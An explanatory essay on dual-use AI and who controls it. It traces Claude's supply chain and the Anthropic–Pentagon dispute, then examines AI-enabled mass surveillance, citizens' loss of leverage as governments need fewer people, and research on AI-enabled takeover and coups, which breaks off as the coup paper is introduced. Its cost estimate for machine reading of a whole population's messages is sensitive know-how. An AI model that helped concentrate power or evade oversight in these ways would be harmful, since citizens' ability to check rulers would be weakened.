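# Dual-use AI and the division of power among states, companies and citizens

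## What is dual-use AI, and what power over it is there to divide?

Dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) has both civilian and military uses or, in a second sense of the term, both beneficial and harmful ones. The most capable AI models of the 2020s fit both descriptions. A model such as Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, can summarise a contract, write software, search a million messages for a name and help a military staff plan an operation, with little or no redesign. Private companies build most such models, and governments buy and regulate them. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought in court over limits on what the military may do with Claude. The case raises the wider question of how to divide control of the technology among governments, companies, citizens and countries so that whoever holds it can still be corrected.

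### Two meanings of "dual use"

The older meaning of "dual-use" comes from arms control and export law, and distinguishes civilian from military use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013) defines a dual-use item in American law as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. According to EUR-Lex's summary, EU law covers items with both civil and military uses, expressly including software, and adds controls to prevent cyber-surveillance technology from being used to violate human rights.

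The later meaning contrasts beneficial and harmful uses, and it developed in biology. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) traces it to the Fink Report, a US study of biological research, and to a federal biosecurity board that adopted the report's definition in 2007. The concern is research whose results someone else could directly misapply, whether or not a military is involved. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this meaning when it defined a "dual-use foundation model" by the dangerous tasks the model performs well. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) quotes the order's examples, which include making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and automating the search for software flaws to attack. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Dual-Use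 and Trustworthy?*, a study of how AI research spreads between civilian and defence work, writing on technology generally has been drifting from the civil–military sense of the term towards the beneficial–harmful one.

Whether a use is military or civilian does not determine whether it is harmful. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, give the example of a quantum brain scanner that checks soldiers for blast injuries, a military use that few would call harmful. *Ethical prompting* gives a civilian example, warning that others could use monitoring tools that help carers look after disabled people for surveillance or coercion. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens conclude that "dual use" classifies a technology and cannot settle whether a given use is right, which depends on the user, the purpose and the setting. This matters for AI because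 a police search through a whole country's messages is a civilian use, yet citizens may have more reason to fear it than most military uses.

### The same skills in a hospital and a drone unit

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" when it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. In a 2025 study, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, judged from early evidence that generative AI appears to have these traits.

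*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* argues that, as a military technology, AI resembles the combustion engine more than a missile. Its best example is image recognition. The same basic ability to find and label objects quickly lets software tag holiday photographs, identify products in a shop and, in a US military programme called Project Maven, sort through drone video. That essay dealt with narrow systems, each trained for one job. A current general-purpose model has many such skills at once, and the illustrative jobs below call on the same four skills.

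| Skill | Hospital | Police database | Drone unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading text | Summarise a patient's notes | Pull names and contacts out of seized messages | Condense intercepted radio traffic |
| Recognising images | Flag a shadow on a scan | Match a face from a street camera | Pick out a vehicle in video |
| Planning | Schedule operating theatres | Assign patrols | Choose routes and the order of targets |
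| Writing code | Connect the laboratory to patient records | Join two databases that were separate | Change flight software after the enemy starts jamming |

A maker cannot remove a model's ability to read an intercepted letter without also removing its ability to read a doctor's letter. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and write conditions into a contract. But institutions usually decide what to use a model for when they connect it to their own records, cameras or machines, and the people who make that decision seldom work for the company that trained it. Concepts can be dual-use too. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and robot swarms in disaster response, points out that a "vulnerability assessment" can serve flood victims, migrants at a border or an army looking at enemy targets, with very different political effects in each case.

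The essay on the balance of power also allowed that the most important military uses might come out of defence laboratories and have no civilian equivalent. That may still prove true for parts of weapon guidance, but it has not been true for staff work. In a statement on its dispute with the government, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among US national security agencies' uses of Claude.

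### One model, from chips to deployment

Claude is a convenient model to trace because Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing and its lawsuits against the government document many of the steps.

Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD supply the types of chip that Claude runs on. They rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes advanced chips to other firms' designs. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic told investors TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. The US government also influences chip supply by limiting exports of the most advanced chips to China.

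Anthropic rents most of its compute, the computing power for training and running models, from other companies. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was running on a million Amazon chips spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of them answered customers' requests by day, and Anthropic switched a portion to training in the evening. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's supply contracts at roughly $800 billion in total. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. But from early 2027 either side can end the deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, on 90 days' notice, so a supplier that competes with Anthropic could withdraw a large block of chips.

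Training is the step where the maker comes closest to sole control. Engineers run huge amounts of text and other data through the chips and adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. In later rounds, they shape what the model will refuse to do. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of it went to training, research and internal use. Who controls the company therefore matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as leaving the founders in charge for a long time. Together they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while a separate trust elects most of the directors. Amazon has invested about $18 billion for an economic stake of roughly 9%, and Google about $23 billion for at least 6.6%.

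Anyone with a model's finished weights and enough compute can run it. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights to itself. The makers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download, and then have no practical way to control who runs the model or why.

Most of Claude's customers send requests to a data centre and receive answers, often through a middleman, without ever handling the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their own cloud customers, and those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The prospectus describes the three as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts that Claude reached American defence and intelligence agencies in a similar way, through a November 2024 partnership with Amazon and the data-analysis contractor Palantir.

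In the last step, deployment, somebody puts the model to use. The maker can still notice abuse by an ordinary customer and close the account, but apparently cannot do so inside a classified network. Anthropic told an appeals court that once the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, has deployed Claude, the company cannot see what happens or shut the model down, as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic added that the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. The government at first disputed Anthropic's account, then dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the deployed version, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates.

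### Four powers inside "control"

"Control of AI" covers at least four separate powers, held by different people: to build a model, to use it, to set or refuse the terms of its use, and to inspect or stop it.

Only a few companies can build a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and the contracts above give an idea of why. Governments used to lead in technologies this important, as they did in the space race. The war analyst Paul Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the Pentagon alone accounted for 36% of the world's research and development spending in 1960, but only about 3% by the 2020s. A handful of firms now lead the development of AI, and armies and intelligence agencies have to get it from them. A state can still hinder foreign developers by withholding chips. Citizens don't directly take part in building frontier models, though some can modify an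 open-weight one.

Use is spread far more widely. Agencies, businesses and private people rent many of the same models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run open-weight models. Users with the same access still differ in power. A citizen can have a model read a ministry's published budget, while the ministry can use the same model to analyze tax and police records that nobody else holds, and it has officers to act on the result.

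Companies write the initial terms of use, and they sometimes turn customers away. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes two limits the company insisted on with the Pentagon. One ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, which means collecting or analysing information about a whole population rather than about named suspects. The other ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Pentagon instead demanded an "any lawful use" term, which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the maker's policy. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The designation is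 a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from certain contracts.

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, and the courts split. A federal court in California set aside one designation in August. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A company can thus refuse the government's terms, but the government can penalize it heavily for refusing. The Pentagon can also buy from other companies, so one company's refusal limits it only to the extent that the others refuse too. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI. By mid-June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

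The power to inspect or stop a model is divided among companies and governments. Its maker can examine it and withdraw it from ordinary customers, and cloud companies could in principle withhold the machines it runs on. Governments have shown the greatest power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Outsiders who want to inspect a closed model depend mostly on what its maker chooses to publish, what the maker must disclose under securities law, and what comes out in lawsuits.

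### Democratic constraint

Citizens themselves hold only one of the four powers, the power to use AI. For the other three, they rely on democratic constraint, which is the ability of voters, legislatures, courts, the press and officials to stop or correct those who hold power.

Part of this constraint is formal. Elections remove governments, courts strike down unlawful orders, and statutes define what an agency may do. The other part is practical and mostly not written into constitutions. Rulers need many people to cooperate, including soldiers, clerks, engineers, police officers and taxpayers. If enough of them refuse an order, lawful or not, nobody carries it out. The formal part depends on the practical one, since a court ruling takes effect only because officials obey it. AI could weaken both by letting a state learn far more about its citizens and govern with the help of fewer of them.

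The Anthropic dispute involved both formal and practical constraint. The courts' review of Hegseth's decision was a formal constraint, but the appeals court ruled in late September, more than three months after the Pentagon had reported moving most of its AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal was a practical constraint, because the government wanted its cooperation and did not get it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of the alternative suppliers, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But Anthropic is not a democratic institution, and a government that answers to voters has a serious argument that it, rather than a contractor, should decide how its armed forces fight.

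Handing all four powers to whichever actor seems most trustworthy would not be enough either. To keep a stranger from designing a pathogen with a model's help, somebody has to guard the weights, monitor what users ask for and cut off dangerous users. A government or company that can do this can also monitor and cut off journalists, opponents and rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how institutions might cope with very rapid AI progress, counts both dangers among its "grand challenges": new weapons such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms, and a takeover by whichever people control the strongest AI. It recommends guarding against a takeover by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier models available to many parties. But each additional party with access might misuse the models, and an authority strong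 enough to police them all would itself be hard to restrain.

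## How does AI change what a state can learn about its citizens?

For most of history, states needed people to read the letters they seized and listen to the telephones they tapped. They did not have enough people to monitor the whole population, so they had to choose whom to watch. This shortage protected many people from surveillance, even in countries where the courts offered no protection.

### The labour of reading

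The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, went unusually far to overcome that shortage. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the office that took over its files. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, estimates that it had one employee for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), citing a historian's study, reported that about one East German in 100 was an informer in 1989.

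Much of the Stasi's surveillance was clerical work. Officers in postal uniforms sat in concealed rooms at 15 sorting offices and filtered East Germany's letters by set criteria, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the agency's records. From the 1970s the agency made more use of X-rays and of machines that opened and resealed envelopes, which sped up the handling of letters, but a person still had to read them. The Stasi's central card file eventually covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Even with its huge staff, the agency studied only some of them closely. Jedlitschka notes that some personal files held only a few pages, while others ran to more than a hundred volumes.

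### What a machine reader would cost

If 100 million people in a country each wrote 3,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, reading it all at 200 words a minute would take 15 minutes per person, or 25 million hours in total. On eight-hour shifts, the state would need about 3.1 million readers every day, or one for every 32 inhabitants. The Stasi had about one employee or informer for every 59 East Germans.

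A language model processes the same text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so the country produces about 400 billion tokens a day. Companies charge by the million tokens and their prices vary widely, so the table assumes three prices, ranging from those of small, cheap models to those of expensive ones.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Yearly cost per human reader replaced |
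| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | $40,000 | $15 million | $5 |
| $1 | $400,000 | $146 million | $47 |
| $10 | $4 million | $1.46 billion | $467 |

Even at the highest price, replacing a reader for a year costs less than an American office clerk earns in a week, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on which model the state picks.

The sum covers little more than reading each message once. The state first has to obtain the messages, many of which are stored on foreign companies' servers or encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Connecting what someone wrote today with what a friend wrote last year requires storage and processing the text again. The model will misread some jokes, slang and quotations, and somebody has to decide what to do about the people it flags. Once reading is cheap, the main practical limits on surveillance are access to the data and the capacity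 to act on the results.

### Buying what the police may not demand

In the United States, the law on government access to personal information has a gap that predates AI. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant. But in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily hand to a third party, as Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) recounts. That case concerned a list of dialled telephone numbers, but the government could later use the same "third-party doctrine" to argue that people had given up their privacy in whatever their phones passed to a company, including where they had been.

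The court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of location data from a phone company without a warrant, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). The legal briefing *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) explains that the court ruled that collecting even seven days of such data was a search, because the records reveal so much about a person's life.

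In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended the protection of location data to much shorter periods. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had used a "geofence warrant", which asks a company for information about the phones near a crime scene at a given time. The court held that obtaining a user's location history from Google was a search even if it covered only a limited time, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as ending the third-party doctrine for many digital services. In their view, protection now depends on how sensitive the data are and whether the user shared them for the company to see or use.

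In all three cases the police asked a company for the records. The government can also buy data. A phone app, perhaps a step counter, passes its user's location to a data broker, which sells it to advertisers and will also sell it to a government agency. Ruiz (2026), in *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant*, points out that the government needs legal process to make a phone company hand over years of someone's movements, yet can buy the same information from a company that extracted it through an app.

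Congress told federal agencies in 2015 to stop collecting Americans' data in bulk, and some agencies turned to buying it. In March 2026 FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to the Senate that the bureau buys commercial data and declined to promise to stop buying location data, according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026). Patel's predecessor indicated in 2023 that the FBI had backed away from location data derived from advertising. The Pentagon and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have also had contracts for tools that use brokers' phone-location data.

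Patel spoke three months before *Chatrie*. Opponents of the purchases can now argue that people have a privacy interest in the location records themselves, however the government gets them. But *Chatrie* concerned a demand backed by a warrant, and a court could treat a voluntary sale differently. In November 2026 the campaign group Demand Progress published *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!*, which still listed the data-broker loophole among those it wanted Congress to close.

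AI matters most after an agency has bought the data. Brokers' location records usually carry no name, but KIOS reports that police tools can show where a device is at night and during working hours, which is often enough to identify the owner. An agency can add car registrations, utility bills, credit information and web browsing. A model might then infer from weekly hour-long visits to a clinic that the owner is ill, or from three evenings near a party office that the owner has joined a campaign, though the owner told nobody either thing. The agency obtained each record lawfully and needed no further search to draw the conclusion. In *Carpenter* the court did consider how much a series of locations reveals, but it was ruling on one kind of record that police had demanded, not on what software may infer from a dozen kinds that an agency had bought.

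Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in February 2026 that AI could assemble purchased records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life—automatically and at massive scale". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described this kind of inference as an ability "not contemplated by current civil liberties law". Amodei had a stake in the issue because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about such surveillance, but 133 advocacy groups had raised the same concern in a letter to Congress in March. Common Dreams' *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance* says the letter cited a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has used a model this way on Americans.

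### Congress in late 2026

The debate over the broker gap has become tied to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The collection includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it for those Americans' communications. Ruiz reports that the FBI made 3.4 million warrantless searches of Americans' communications in 2021. Reformers want to require warrants for these searches and for purchases from brokers, and they have pressed for both when the law was due to expire.

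In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029, with extra internal reviews and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The House then failed to pass a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired that month.

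Collection under Section 702 has continued since the law expired, because existing court orders allow it until March 17, 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a split among Democrats, who take control of both houses in January. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, their senior members on the intelligence committees, want to renew the law before then, though Warner thinks this can happen only as part of a larger bill. Senator Ron Wyden opposes any renewal this year without major reforms. The expiry did not affect purchases from brokers, which never depended on Section 702.

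Oversight inside the executive branch has weakened. President Trump fired all three Democrats on the independent board that reviews surveillance programmes, and the FBI closed the office that audited its own Section 702 searches, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026).

### Facial recognition and protest in China

A government may learn more about its citizens without gaining more control over them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI surveillance reduces protest. They collected reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from the news. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. Public security agencies, mostly police, accounted for 28,023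 of the contracts. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

Police in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. This correlation doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials can't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens locally. A statistical procedure chose the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more purchases,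 with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. When there was no unrest elsewhere, the weather did not predict purchases.

The team also used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest. They looked at how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in each prefecture, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, which would make a direct comparison of places with and without it misleading. The weather's effect was about a quarter smaller where the police's accumulated AI purchases were one standard deviation higher, and about half as large where their purchases of both AI and high-resolution cameras were that much higher. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. The result for other public bodies counts against the idea that well-run, technically advanced local governments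 have fewer protests anyway.

This second finding is less secure than the first. In the basic version, the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it is significant at the 5% level with some other controls. The police's earlier purchases, unlike the weather, were also not random, so a prefecture that bought facial recognition may also have changed its policing in ways the data don't capture. Beraja and colleagues checked two possibilities, police hiring and the career incentives of local officials, and found that neither explained the result.

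The companies benefited too. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6%. About half of these were for commercial customers, though the program that sorted products by customer had a median accuracy of only 72%. Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers over the following year, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. So the software was replacing some patrol officers as well as giving the police more information.

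This evidence covers one authoritarian country and one kind of AI, and the data end before general-purpose language models came into wide use. The contracts show what police bought, but not how they used it. News reports may also miss protests, although Beraja and colleagues found similar counts in other sources, including Radio Free Asia. Their evidence suggests that police facial recognition probably made some protests less likely, but they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

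### Exports and use by democracies

A government that can't build such systems can buy them. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by the Chinese facial-recognition companies, and found that a police contract after unrest tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting. A domestic crackdown can thus help pay for products that later reach foreign buyers. Democracies export surveillance technology too. The team's sources, which span 75 countries, list German security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police, as well as a Huawei "safe city" system in Laos. These records show who sold what to whom, but they don't establish that the systems reduced protest in the buying countries, where police may lack the databases or trained staff that Chinese police have.

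Local police in the United States have built a large tracking network using cameras that read licence plates. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Unveil Bill to Ban Federal Use of License Plate Readers* reports that members of Congress call Flock Safety the largest supplier and say it has more than 120,000 cameras recording 20 billion vehicles a month. Flock says its technology has helped solve about a million crimes. KBIA's *Josh Hawley bill would keep drivers' Flock data from being sold* (2026) reports that the Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group, has documented 258 cases of plate-reader abuse since 2018. In one, police in Lenexa, Kansas, tracked a man's movements after he wrote a newspaper column criticising them. In September 2026 prosecutors charged five Indianapolis officers with using Flock data to track former partners and stalk strangers.

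The 258 cases include only abuse that somebody discovered, so we can't use them to estimate how common abuse is. But Americans had ways to discover it. Reporters used the system's search logs to find that police from other states had searched local data hundreds of thousands of times. A federal jury in Texas found that a sheriff's office had used plate readers in a scheme of unconstitutional traffic stops, and politicians of both parties proposed limits on the cameras. A columnist in an authoritarian state would have been far less likely to learn about the tracking, let alone to see the police restrained.

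The public evidence on language models from 2025 and 2026 is more about what agencies have sought than about measured effects. Besides the Pentagon's reported request, ICE asked companies in early 2026 about "commercial Big Data and Ad Tech" for its investigations. KIOS reports that ICE was then expanding its surveillance of protesters and people who record its agents, using tools that included facial recognition and licence-plate data. None of this evidence is comparable to that in *AI-tocracy*, and applying the Chinese results to language models requires assuming that software that reads text deters people much as facial recognition does.

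### False alarms and hidden opinions

One objection to searching everyone is that most of the people flagged will be innocent. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are planning violence. A model that correctly flags 99% of them, and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, produces 990 correct names and about a million false ones, so fewer than one flagged person in a thousand is planning violence. A second, more expensive model could recheck the list, but it may wrongly flag the same jokes and quotations, and investigators would still have to look into whoever remained.

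The underlying data are also often poor. A plate reader records a car but not its driver. A broker's location file covers only phones with certain apps, and a whole family may share one phone. These flaws are a serious obstacle for a police force that has to prove its case in court, but they matter less to a government that mainly wants to frighten people. Jedlitschka argues that the Stasi's power rested on the myth that it was everywhere, and that people's fear of it came partly from what they did not know. Someone who might lose a job because a model misread a message has reason to write less, even if the model is usually right.

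People who know their government reads what they write stop writing what they think. The more a government punishes what it finds, the more of its data will be insincere agreement. An AI model might still detect who has fallen silent or changed friends, which a human censor would probably miss, but these are only indirect signs of people's opinions.

East Germany's collapse is a reason not to equate information about citizens with control over them. In the autumn of 1989 hundreds of thousands of people took to the streets, and by January the government had to dissolve the Stasi, whose employees were stunned by how fast events moved. AI that could read every letter might have helped to save the regime if it fell because it had misjudged the public mood, but would have made little difference if it fell because too few people were still willing to enforce its orders.

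## What happens to citizens' power when governments need fewer people?

Even when a government knows who its opponents are, it still needs people to arrest them, staff its offices, fight its wars and pay its taxes. Those people can refuse, strike, desert or ask for something in return. If AI could do their work, citizens would lose that source of power.

The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers, even dictators, depend on other people's work.
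2. These people can therefore withhold their work or bargain with it. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and taxpayers may demand a say in how the government spends their money.
3. AI may become able to do much of this work, and rulers may choose to use it.
4. People whose work a ruler no longer needs have less to withhold, so they can obtain less in return.

The first two steps are claims about history, and the third is a forecast. The fourth holds only if laws, elections and habit fail to protect people the government no longer needs.

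Citizens could lose power well before machines do everything. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers and police officers and needs 60,000 of them to hold the country. If 40,001 refuse, the ruler falls. If machines take over half of the work, the ruler needs only 30,000 people, and 70,001 have to refuse.

### Mass armies and the vote

Bradley Craycraft, a US Army major, makes a bold version of the historical claim in *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), an opinion piece that contains no data. He argues that medieval kings fought with a small class of expensive knights and could mostly ignore everyone else. Once a commoner with a cheap firearm was deadlier than a knight, he says, kings needed commoners in large numbers and had to offer them rights and a shared national identity.

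*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tests one part of this story, the link between technology and the size of armies. It uses data on army size and the share of the population under arms for 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. It compares each country with itself over time, looking for changes after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in a war; and 1970, a threshold year for cruise missiles. Armies grew sharply after 1859 and shrank after 1970, but the paper finds no clear change after 1789. Before railways, an army of millions would have used up all the food within reach and starved. With railways, a state could field up to a tenth of its population.

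In a second test, the team added the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles, and controlled for population, income and political regime, among other things. Countries with more track mobilized more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilized fewer. The jumps after 1859 and 1970 were then no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if the technology explained them. But states that wanted large armies might have built more railways for that reason. Onorato and colleagues respond with evidence that governments expecting war usually took over railways or influenced their routes, and seldom added track. They offer no similar evidence for cruise missiles, so their case is weaker for the shrinking of armies, which is the change that resembles what AI might do.

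None of this shows that large armies won anyone political rights. The economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that elites who needed conscripts began to provide public services and took less for themselves. They argue that this need also led elites to try to make the population more uniform. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) makes a similar argument about the vote. In its model, conscripts fight hard only if they expect a reward, and an elite that cannot credibly promise one may have to share political power instead.

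Some cases fit the idea that conscription leads governments to widen the vote. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, two years after it introduced conscription, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when it was drafting men who were too young to vote. But Britain had also widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscripting anyone, and Russia introduced near-universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Major wars also bring strikes, shortages and revolutions, whose effects are hard to separate from those of conscription.

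Citizens' rights at home seem to rest on more than the army's need for recruits. Armies have shrunk since 1970, and the United States ended its draft in 1973, yet Americans did not lose the vote. Voters may, however, be losing some control over foreign wars. Craycraft grants that volunteer forces and long-range strikes have already distanced voters from their country's wars, but adds that these still put pilots and ground teams at risk, while fully autonomous forces would not. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit and argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in about 2017, pointed out that remotely controlled vehicles would spare soldiers just as well.

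### When soldiers refuse

A ruler may also need soldiers and police officers at home, to use against the population. The best-known evidence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compiled 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Large nonviolent campaigns drew in people with relatives and friends in the security forces, and campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of those forces defected.

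Defection is linked to success partly because soldiers are more willing to abandon a government that already looks likely to fall. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns also changes over time. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, and suggested that governments had become better at resisting them. Even so, it is hard to find a ruler who stayed in power after most of the army and police had stopped obeying.

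Security forces have often obeyed terrible orders. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. But the government put him on trial, and the army, including his own troops under other commanders, killed hundreds of people or more. Bogosian argues that soldiers rarely deliberate about killing. They learn procedures and follow orders they take to be lawful. In an artillery strike, one person requests fire, others check the coordinates, and a crew fires without seeing the target. On this view, little deliberation is lost if a machine applies the same rules instead.

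Soldiers' refusal can restrain a ruler even if it is rare. Before ordering soldiers to shoot, a ruler has to guess how many will disobey and whether they will turn their weapons on the ruler. This risk deters rulers from giving some orders that soldiers would have carried out. With machines, a ruler could test in advance whether they will obey. Bogosian expected that machines capable enough to replace soldiers would probably also treat strange and apparently unlawful orders with suspicion. That is possible, but it depends on their training, which the ruler may control.

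### Governments that live on oil

Citizens also have leverage because governments depend on their taxes. Political scientists call a state that lives on other income, such as oil revenue, a "rentier state". According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxing AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state.

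The evidence on oil is disputed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences. But a country may be both authoritarian and dependent on oil because it never developed other industries or strong institutions, and such a comparison can miss this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries for much longer, using data reaching back to the nineteenth century, and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the money.

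If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of oil income depends on how much of it reaches the ruler directly. It also matters whether a country was democratic before it found oil. Norway was already an established democracy, and remained one. Oil seems more likely to help an existing autocracy survive than to turn a democracy into one, which is mildly reassuring for countries that already have working elections.

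The comparison with AI is loose, because an oil state can sell to foreigners however productive its own people are, whereas AI companies sell much of their output to firms and households at home. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments in rich countries still depend heavily on people who work. If that changed and a government drew most of its revenue from five AI companies, it would have to listen to them, and they might take over the influence that citizens used to have as taxpayers.

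### Coups with fewer conspirators

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most abrupt way this could go wrong. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, few of them in mature democracies. They think coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Someone planning a coup has to persuade many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways.

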